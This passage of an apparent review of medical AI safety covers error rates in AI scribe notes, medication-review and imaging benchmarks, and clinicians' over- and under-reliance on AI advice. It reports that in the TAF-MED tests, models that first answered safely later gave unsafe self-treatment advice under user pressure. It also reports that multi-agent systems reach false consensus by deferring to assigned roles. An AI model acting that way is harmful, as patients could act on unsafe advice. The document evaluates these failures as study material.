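The census's main methodological result came from repeating part of the review with a more lenient instruction. Fox and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and told it to keep any finding, even a minor one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same.

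| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidate errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction alone raised the share of confirmed candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%. The lenient review confirmed every error that the full panel had confirmed, plus 889 more. The share of notes containing an error is therefore about a quarter by the full panel's standard and nearly all by the lenient one.

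Some evidence suggests that clinicians would be closer to the lenient end, though neither figure is the true rate. In a blind check, a physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. They also reviewed 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all of them to be genuine errors. However, the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they reviewed, so they may have been inclined to agree with any flag.

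A vendor's error rate therefore means little unless the buyer knows who reviewed the notes and what instructions they followed. Two products are comparable only if the same reviewer applied the same standard to the same consultations, and even then their ranking can depend on which standard was used. The share of candidate errors confirmed was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best under the strict standard, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient one, which also reversed the order of the two worse products.

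Error rates also depend on whether they are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study by Asgari and colleagues, in which doctors found hallucinations (fabricated or unsupported content) in 1.47% of note sentences. If each note had 50 sentences and errors fell on them independently, about half of all notes would contain at least one hallucination, which is more than one note in three.

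The strict standard also makes omissions look rarer than they probably are. They made up 23.1% of the confirmed findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits by human reviewers. The panel confirmed 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabrications but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. A reviewer can check a statement against the transcript, but needs clinical judgement to decide whether a missing fact belonged in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a hurried reader might not look.

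Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so he has a commercial interest in buyers examining error rates closely. The researchers did not use a Composo product to produce the results, and they published their prompts and all 618 findings. They did not name the scribes or publish the notes, so nobody else can check the figures for each product.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) likewise reports that the apparent safety of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed with the choice of judge.

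Many developers use a second language model to check notes automatically. A companion paper to the census, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), measured how often eight such judges scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical clean one. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The judges' rates were 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it omitted something.

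Detection improved when the researchers had the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes. A cheaper version caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, so it still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. The model calls for the whole census cost about $530, or less than a dollar a note, so computing cost is not the main obstacle.

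### Medication reviews that find the problem but not the right response

An advice tool has to recommend what should happen next, whereas a scribe only has to record what happened. The NHS medication study from December 2025 shows that a model can be much better at noticing a problem than at solving it. Normand and colleagues gave the records of 277 real patients in Cheshire and Merseyside to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model released in August 2025. For each patient, the model had to list medication problems and propose what to do about them. An experienced clinician then judged the answers.

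The model gave fully correct answers for only 130 of 277 patients (46.9%), even though it did very well by the usual measures. It flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, a sensitivity of 100%, and correctly cleared 59 of the 71 who did not, a specificity of 83.1%. But a flag counted as correct even if the model had misidentified some of the problems. It identified all the problems in only 121 of the 206 patients, and its proposed response was fully right for 71 of those 121. The 130 fully correct answers are these 71 plus the 59 patients it correctly cleared.

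The researchers sorted 178 failures into five categories.

| Category | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was missing | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of a drug interaction, without specialist advice, at the risk of a serious relapse |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting for the patient | 49 | Restarting all the heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped nine months earlier |
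| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a mistake, when the patient needed both tablets to make up the dose |
| False facts | 25 | Stating that a heart medicine, Monomil XL, contained a different drug, clopidogrel |
| Unsafe steps towards a sensible goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors. Most of the others involved medically sound ideas that were wrong for the patient or the moment, so a reader who checks only the facts would miss them.

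A clinician also graded the harm each recommendation would probably have caused if someone had followed it without review. About 48% of the failures would have caused no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One, a recommendation to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately, could have caused severe harm. No patient received the advice, because the study used past records. Normand and colleagues point out that the low share of serious cases may be partly due to the task, since changes to long-term medicines usually carry less immediate danger than emergency prescribing.

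The reported accuracy of 95.7% is probably too high, because the clinician saw the model's answer while judging each patient, which may have encouraged agreement. To estimate the effect, the researchers ran the model ten times on the same records. The model repeated its answer 96.4% of the time for patients it had originally flagged, but only 62.9% of the time for those it had cleared. At those rates, a fresh run would have matched the clinician's yes-or-no verdicts for about 87.8% of patients.

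The sample was also unusual because the researchers deliberately included many patients with likely medication problems. Nearly three-quarters had one, so 94.5% of the model's flags were correct. If only one patient in five had a problem, about 60% of flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

Some failures may have come from the prompt, which required specific, decisive actions because the researchers wanted to avoid a model that simply told everyone to seek medical advice. The records also contained codes but no free-text notes, so the model could not have read a doctor's explanation of why a frail patient had stopped her medicines. But scores were lower for patients taking 15 or more medicines than for those taking four or fewer, and patients with long medication lists most need a review.

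### Hard cases and newer models

The model in the NHS study is now over a year old. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, October 2026) tested more recent systems on 32 real cases, almost all with an X-ray or other image. An orthopaedic surgeon graded each answer against the patient's documented course, and 19 physicians reviewed the grades. An open-ended answer passed only if following it as given would have been acceptable care.

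The systems passed 47 of 224 evaluations (21.0%). Microsoft Copilot and Sarvam 105B each passed 8 of the 32 cases. Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5 and Perplexity Sonar 2.0 each passed 7, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and DeepSeek Vision each passed 5. The differences are too small to rank the systems.

Sharma and colleagues group 18 failure modes into five families. The first is misreading the image, often by stopping at the first abnormality. On one X-ray with two fractures, only two of the seven systems identified both. The second is poor reasoning from findings to treatment. All seven failed on the case of a 73-year-old woman who had fallen three years after a knee replacement. Most diagnosed a fracture but disagreed about which bone it was in, and two recommended replacing the joint again, which she did not need.

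The third family is poor use of the patient's history. In one case, for which the researchers had written a misleading history, all seven systems chose the right option from a list, but three had misread the image. The fourth is inconsistency. ChatGPT, for example, gave different diagnoses for the same patient on different dates. The fifth is sensitivity to the form of the question. Six cases appeared both as multiple-choice and as open questions, and in 16 of 42 comparisons a system passed one form and failed the other.

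ClinEdge does not measure everyday error rates, because the researchers chose cases they expected the systems to get wrong. No doctors attempted the same cases, so the results do not show how the systems compare with doctors. The researchers may sell evaluations against the 28 cases they have kept private.

Other recent tests suggest that newer models are not necessarily safer. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared nine models on cancer decisions and counted "hard failures", in which a model overreached unsafely or committed to a plan too early. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which were among the newest models tested, had hard-failure rates of 20.6% and 20.9% on 1,586 items drawn from US cancer guidelines. The other seven, all more cautious, had rates of 4.2% to 7.7%.

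Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark tested 20 language models and four tools that search for evidence before answering. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports, in its summary of the results, that recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases and that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Omission is therefore a danger in advice as well as in notes. A tool can look competent when it recommends a reasonable treatment but leaves out the urgent test.

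Standard warnings, such as advice to consult a professional, are a poor guide to whether a model invents facts, omits information or gives unsafe advice. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted how often mental-health answers included this advice, using 855 answers from each model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far older and weaker model than the others, included it in 93.0% of answers, compared with 90.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 84.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 79.4% for Claude Fable 5.

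### False details and false agreement

In ClinEdge's misleading-history case, the error came from the input. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) studied a similar weakness. They put a fabricated detail in each written case and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on it. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and prompts. GPT-4o, now an old model, performed best.

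The test does not measure how often models hallucinate in normal use. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, classes it as unrealistic because the researchers deliberately misrepresented the case. But real records do contain unintended false details, including some that scribes add. If a note wrongly records an aspirin allergy, an advice tool that later reads the note may base a treatment plan on the error.

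How serious a hallucination is depends on what the model invents. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested five models on orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They argue that a plain hallucination rate counts an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol equally, although a clinician who acted on the protocol could injure someone.

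Asking several models and trusting the answer they share works as a safeguard only if the models make different mistakes. In ClinEdge, all seven systems failed 11 of the 32 cases, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases a majority chose the same wrong option. The second result is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it looks, because the researchers had taken several of the wrong options from the systems' answers to open questions. The open questions provide better evidence. On one hip X-ray, for example, all seven systems missed the same second fracture.

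Some developers build the second opinion into the product. In a medical multi-agent system, several copies of a language model take roles such as cardiologist and radiologist, exchange views and produce a joint answer. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), Zhu, Gu and colleagues examined six such designs on questions about medical texts and images. They read 720 discussion logs, produced with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and identified ten ways the discussions failed. They then used an automated auditor to check 14,400 cases for these failures.

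In 98.4% of cases, agents repeated their first opinions instead of returning to the evidence. An unsupported statement about the facts or the image appeared in 16.6% of cases and often remained in later rounds. In 28.8%, the final answer gave weight to an agent's assigned role instead of evidence, so an agent labelled "specialist" could prevail even though it might be the same model as the others. The final answer overrode a correct minority in 5.1%. The group was more accurate than a single model in some combinations of model and test, but often less accurate where the single model was already strong.

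These rates are approximate. When medical experts checked a sample, they rejected 48 of the auditor's 200 flags and found 6 failures among 200 items it had passed. The tests also used stored benchmark questions and involved no patients. Even so, a clinician who receives only the joint answer cannot tell whether all five agents examined the scan or four of them repeated the first one's mistake.

### What retrieval, rule-based checks and abstention can fix

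Retrieval is the most common proposal for reducing fabrication. Before the model answers, the software searches a trusted source, such as a national drug formulary, and adds the relevant passages to the input. The model in the NHS medication study had no reference sources, so the study gives a rough estimate of the most that retrieval could achieve. If retrieval had prevented every factual failure, 153 of the 178 failures would have remained. It might have prevented a few of those too, but a formulary doesn't record why a particular frail patient stopped her medicines.

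There is little direct evidence on the effect of retrieval. Perplexity, the only search-based answer engine in ClinEdge, passed 7 of 32 cases, which was in the middle of the range. However, finding better text does little to help a system that has misread an X-ray. Retrieval also needs ongoing maintenance, because somebody must keep withdrawn guidance out of the library.

Rule-based checks compare the output with fixed data, such as maximum doses, known interactions and the ingredients of each product. A lookup would have caught the claim that Monomil XL contains clopidogrel. But these checks would have missed several of the scribe errors, because half the intended dose of paracetamol is still an ordinary dose and nifedipine is a real medicine. The invented aspirin allergy is worse, because an allergy check would accept it and warn the doctor against the right drug. A crude rule against duplicate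 prescriptions would also repeat the model's mistake with the two ramipril tablets.

The studies of scribes and medication reviews did not measure the effect of such rules. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Alber and colleagues, in which a program checked model output against a database of established medical relationships. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the program caught 91.9% of the harmful output, and 81.3% of its flags were correct. The other flags, about one in five, were false, and each false flag takes a clinician's time. The researchers had deliberately trained the models on misinformation, so these figures may not hold for ordinary errors.

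Abstention means the model declines to answer, asks for more information or refers the case to a person. It addresses overconfidence when information is missing, the largest category in the NHS study. When ClinEdge's systems failed a case, none of them expressed uncertainty, requested a better image or declined to answer.

An easily added instruction can reduce hallucinations, but only partly. Omar and colleagues found that a prompt designed for this purpose lowered the average rate at which models elaborated on false details from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, made no significant difference.

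A tool that abstains by referring every patient to a doctor gives no unsafe advice but saves nobody any work, which is why Normand and colleagues asked their model to be decisive. In the cancer comparison, however, hard failures were three to five times as common in the two decisive models. A developer has to choose how readily a model abstains, much as a hospital chooses a threshold, but without a calibrated probability to guide the choice. One possible substitute is to run the model several times and refer the case when the answers differ. In the NHS study, this would have referred many of the patients without a problem, because the model cleared them on some runs and flagged them on others. It would also multiply the computing required and miss any error that the model repeats every time.

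Models that initially refuse can also give unsafe advice later in the conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models with simulated users who said they intended to treat themselves, in 50 conversations per model. Among conversations that began with a safe answer, physicians judged a later answer unsafe in 19% with Grok 4.3, 47.5% with Claude Opus 4.6, 63.4% with GPT-5.4 and all of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who tests only the first reply will therefore overestimate how much protection abstention gives.

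## Trusting the AI too much or too little

Errors in an AI's output usually reach the patient through a person, who can follow the advice or not. The advice can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. A clinician may follow right advice or reject wrong advice, and both are what the hospital wants. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring right advice. Each has its own rate:

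over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

under-reliance rate = right advice not followed / all right advice

How often the clinician agrees with the AI is easier to measure, but it can hide a high over-reliance rate. The table shows two invented clinicians who each make a yes-or-no decision in the same 100 cases, 90 of which the AI gets right.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
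|---|---|---|
| AI right, advice followed | 86 | 80 |
| AI right, advice not followed | 4 | 10 |
| AI wrong, advice followed | 8 | 2 |
| AI wrong, advice not followed | 2 | 8 |
| Agreement with the AI | 94% | 82% |
| Over-reliance rate | 8 / 10 = 80% | 2 / 10 = 20% |
| Under-reliance rate | 4 / 90 = 4% | 10 / 90 = 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 88% | 88% |

Clinician A agrees with the AI 94% of the time but accepts eight of its ten mistakes. If a clinician's choice to follow the advice had nothing to do with whether it was right, the share of wrong advice they accept and the share of correct advice they reject would add up to 100%. A accepts 80% of the wrong advice and rejects 4% of the correct advice, which adds up to 84%, so A is only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. B's rates add up to 31%, so B is much better at telling them apart.

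Both clinicians are correct in 88 cases, so their accuracy is the same despite this difference. But if the model deteriorated until it was wrong in 30 cases out of 100, and both clinicians kept the same rates, A would be correct in about 73 cases and B in about 86.

Appropriate reliance means keeping both rates low. Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so a clinician can follow advice without trusting it. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, report that two radiologists would feel compelled to follow up a finding the software flagged, even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. A survey of trust would not detect that kind of over-reliance.

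The rates in the table are also hard to measure. With only ten wrong outputs, an observed over-reliance rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Establishing which outputs were wrong may also take months of follow-up. And a clinician who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so to measure the AI's influence, researchers need to know what the same clinician, or a comparable group, would have decided without it.

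### Acting on wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a person to act on a false finding, or to overlook a real one because the machine did not flag it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined excessive trust in AI. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

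| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced group chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated the suspicion, which could send a healthy woman for further tests.

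These figures compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions. They include no readings without suggestions, so they do not measure how much accuracy the radiologists lost by having the AI. The test was also artificial. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert, so the problem may have more to do with how people take advice when they are uncertain than with machines.

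Kim and colleagues used a real product, version 4 of mdbrain, which marks possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. The software raised a false alarm on ten of the scans. The three least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm at the falsely flagged site in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan at those sites rose from 9 to 21. The very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both times.

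The same inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the fall could be due to chance. For a trainee, finding every aneurysm may be worth some unnecessary scans. But the study had only three readers at each level, and because the researchers chose scans on which the software had raised true or false alarms, it provides little evidence about aneurysms that the software misses.

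Doctors can also follow wrong advice from a language model, even when consulting it is optional. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 doctors to receive either error-free suggestions from GPT-4o or suggestions with serious errors inserted in three of six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

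One reason may be how much work it takes to check the advice. A radiologist can recheck a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to repeat much of the reasoning that led to it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more often when its output is harder to verify. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI has helped more with finding lesions than with open-ended diagnosis, but notes that no trial has tested the explanation.

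### Missing what the AI did not flag

In the second form of automation bias, the reader has no bad advice to question. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured it with ten experienced readers from the NHS breast screening programme. The readers read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial system made by Lunit. Eye-tracking cameras recorded where they looked.

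The set included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to flag. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. By the simple definition, the over-reliance rate with the AI was about 61%, but the readers missed about 29% when working alone. The difference, 32 percentage points, is a better estimate of the AI's effect. The readers also fixed their gaze on these cases slightly less often with the AI (0.44 times a second) than without it (0.47).

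Part of the drop may have occurred because readers became more reluctant to recall women in the second round, which would have made them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. In the 14 healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, meaning they raised fewer false alarms themselves. No group read the cases twice without AI, so the study cannot rule this out. Low AI scores may also have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas, with suspicion scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked it without AI, but only two did with it.

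The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, gives a more favourable result from real screening. It randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. If readers had been overlooking many cancers that the AI did not flag, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds in the AI arm. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and the trial established that the AI arm was not meaningfully worse.

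The two studies are compatible. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in Taib and colleagues' set, because the researchers chose the cases to include many errors. When the AI misses fewer cancers, a strong tendency to overlook unflagged ones does less harm, and the additional cancers the AI finds can outweigh that harm. MASAI tested a single AI system in one national programme, so another hospital can't assume the same balance of benefit and harm.

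### Explanations that do not protect the reader

Developers often try to prevent over-reliance by having the software show the reasons for its answer. For an X-ray, the explanation is typically an overlay highlighting the areas that most influenced the model. If the overlay highlights something irrelevant, the doctor should be able to discount the advice.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied how AI predictions affected the diagnoses made by 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. After two cases without AI, they saw three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one.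 The researchers randomised participants to see the predictions with or without explanations.

| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased predictions lowered accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% to about 62%. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of that loss, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave accuracy about 4 points below the baseline.

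The explanations contained the information needed to spot the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But an overlay marks an area without stating what the model inferred from it. The participant has to recognise that the area is irrelevant to the diagnosis and then conclude that the prediction is unreliable.

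Explanations may add little even when the AI is helpful. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and explanatory overlays. The gain from adding the overlays was not significant.

One difficulty is that such software generally constructs the explanation after making the prediction. Sánchez notes that the explanation only approximates the model's calculation, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) propose treating such contradictions as a sign that the explanation may be unreliable, and their software runs several explanation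 methods to detect them. Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence of safety, because they could all correctly show that a biased model relies on an irrelevant feature.

### Ignoring right advice

A clinician who always ignores the AI avoids over-reliance but has an under-reliance rate of 100%. Hagiwara and colleagues therefore list excessive reliance and "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to use a machine's advice, as separate hazards. A safety campaign that warns only about excessive reliance could increase algorithm aversion.

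Alert fatigue means that people respond less to alerts after many have been false or unhelpful. Even careful people can develop it. In the general-ward example, about 19 in 20 alerts were false after the committee lowered the threshold, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would usually be right but would miss every sick patient the model had correctly identified.

Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians might become used to an alert over time, or they might be unable to sort the useful alerts from the rest. In the records of 112 primary-care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in a visit, and by 10% for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.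 Response to a newly introduced alert did not decline steadily, which favours the second explanation. These reminders came from written rules, not machine learning, but clinicians have the same problem sorting alerts from either source.

A similar decline has appeared in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera while AI software marks possible growths on the screen. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that doctors responded less to these prompts as they accumulated over a sequence of procedures. Tiredness late in a session could also cause this decline, so the decline alone does not prove that the prompts were responsible.

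If repetition is the main problem, a hospital can suppress reminders that a clinician has already considered for the same patient, without changing the model's threshold. Raising the threshold also reduces alerts, but it leaves more disease unflagged, and Taib and colleagues' results suggest that readers will then miss more of it. They recommend setting thresholds to minimise missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. AuntMinnie reports that they also warn against adding prompts, since median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more. With a given model, lowering the threshold to catch more cancers also adds prompts, so catching more without adding prompts would usually require a more accurate model.

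### Loss of skill

People who depend on AI may also perform worse when it is unavailable. The best-known evidence is a study of four Polish endoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Sánchez appraises in detail. The researchers compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced it into routine practice and the three months after. They measured how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

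The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the introduction of AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after adjustment for other factors.

The main objection is that the researchers did not randomise doctors or centres to use AI. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, perhaps because doctors had changed how they chose which patients to examine without AI. Seasonal changes or a trend unrelated to AI could also have lowered detection. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences the researchers recorded. A stronger study would randomly assign some centres to introduce AI and others to wait, then compare how well doctors in the two groups performed without it.

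Even if AI caused the fall in detection, the doctors may have searched less actively because they had grown used to being prompted, rather than because they had lost skill. That habit might fade quickly, but the study lasted only a few months and cannot show whether detection recovers. It also did not count later cancers, so it shows a risk to patients but not that any were harmed.

The fall in detection without AI also has to be weighed against the gains when the software is on. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If detection without AI fell by 6 points, gains of that size would still increase detection overall if doctors used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of procedures. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different patients and doctors, and much of the 14-point gain came from small adenomas. A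 higher overall detection rate also wouldn't help a patient examined while the software is down.

### Capable models whose users do badly

A model can perform well alone and still fail to help the people who use it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 doctors to work through written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. The median reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

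The trial did not test under-reliance, which is the obvious explanation for its result. Doctors may have rejected correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or asked questions that never produced those suggestions. GPT-4 is also an old model now. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, notes that a later trial of GPT-4 did find a modest improvement on patient-care tasks.

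The gap was wider among the general public. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

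| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group. Some left out important details when describing the scenario, and some chatbots misunderstood what people had written. In other conversations, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition but the person did not include it in the final answer.

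Only the last of these is under-reliance. When a user omits a symptom, the chatbot may give advice that is reasonable for what it was told but wrong for the person described. This is still a model failure. The user should not be blamed for the omission, because a product for the public cannot depend on untrained people knowing which symptoms matter. A doctor would ask about them, and a chatbot offered for this purpose needs to do the same. If a company releases the chatbot because it does well on complete written cases, that is also a system failure, because the company has not tested the way people will use it.

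The scenarios were fictional, so no participant came to harm. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully than the participants did, or give up sooner. All three models are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher score on a test without users would not prove that they do. Bean and colleagues found that simulated users did not predict the problems real people had, which is a reason for caution about tests that use simulated users, such as TAF-MED.

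### Training, displayed uncertainty and deciding first

There is little evidence that training is an effective remedy. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all completed a 20-hour course and were still misled, but without an untrained group, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another randomised trial, in which all 60 doctors had also been trained. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give both groups some wrong advice.

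The content of the training probably matters too. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correct findings, in both cases to build confidence in the AI. A hospital does the same when it introduces a product by demonstrating its successes. It could also show examples of the product's mistakes, chosen from the hospital's own silent running.

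Readers can use an AI's displayed uncertainty to decide when to check more carefully. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, and language models usually don't provide reliable ones.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used other language models to rate the accuracy of ChatGPT-5.1's advice. It gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on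 diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most direct evidence here that changing the interface can reduce the damage from wrong advice, but the doctors received both cues together, so the trial does not show which one worked. The researchers also planted the errors, and three other models may spot a planted error more easily than a mistake they would make themselves. The systems in ClinEdge often failed on the same cases. In cases like those, the traffic light could turn green beside wrong advice and make a doctor more confident in it.

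Software can also withhold advice that is likely to do more harm than good. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which suppressing selected recommendations reduced automation bias. The developer must still predict which recommendations to suppress, and readers need to know when the software has withheld one, or they may assume that it found nothing wrong.

The third remedy is for the reader to record a decision before seeing the AI's. Kim and colleagues instead told their radiologists to examine the AI's marks first. Looking at the scan unaided should help most with findings the AI fails to flag, because the reader has searched the whole image before a missing mark can reassure them. Recording a decision first would also give doctors regular practice without AI and let the hospital measure how often the AI's advice changes a right answer to a wrong one.

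Having doctors decide before they see the AI's answer has two drawbacks. Kim and colleagues' readers took an average of 136 seconds per scan when they saw the AI's marks first, compared with 179 without AI. A full unaided reading would probably cancel that time saving. Doctors may also find it hard to give up a decision they have recorded. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors anchored on their first diagnosis and dismissed correct advice, so deciding first could replace some over-reliance with under-reliance. A hospital that tries it should measure the rates of both.

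Deciding first also requires a clinician who is already looking at the case. A sepsis alert is meant to bring a nurse to a ward patient whom no one has examined since the last round, so nobody can decide about that patient before the alert. For such alerts, the hospital has to rely on a well-chosen threshold and on keeping false alarms few enough that staff keep responding.

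## Whether a clinician's review makes AI output safe

Regulators and health bodies commonly rely on clinicians to catch a model's errors. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before they take effect. The usual name for this arrangement is "human in the loop", and the case for it has five premises:

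1. A clinician sees every output before it affects a patient.
2. The clinician has the time and information to find errors in it.
3. The clinician tends not to make the same errors as the AI.
4. The clinician has the authority to overrule the AI.
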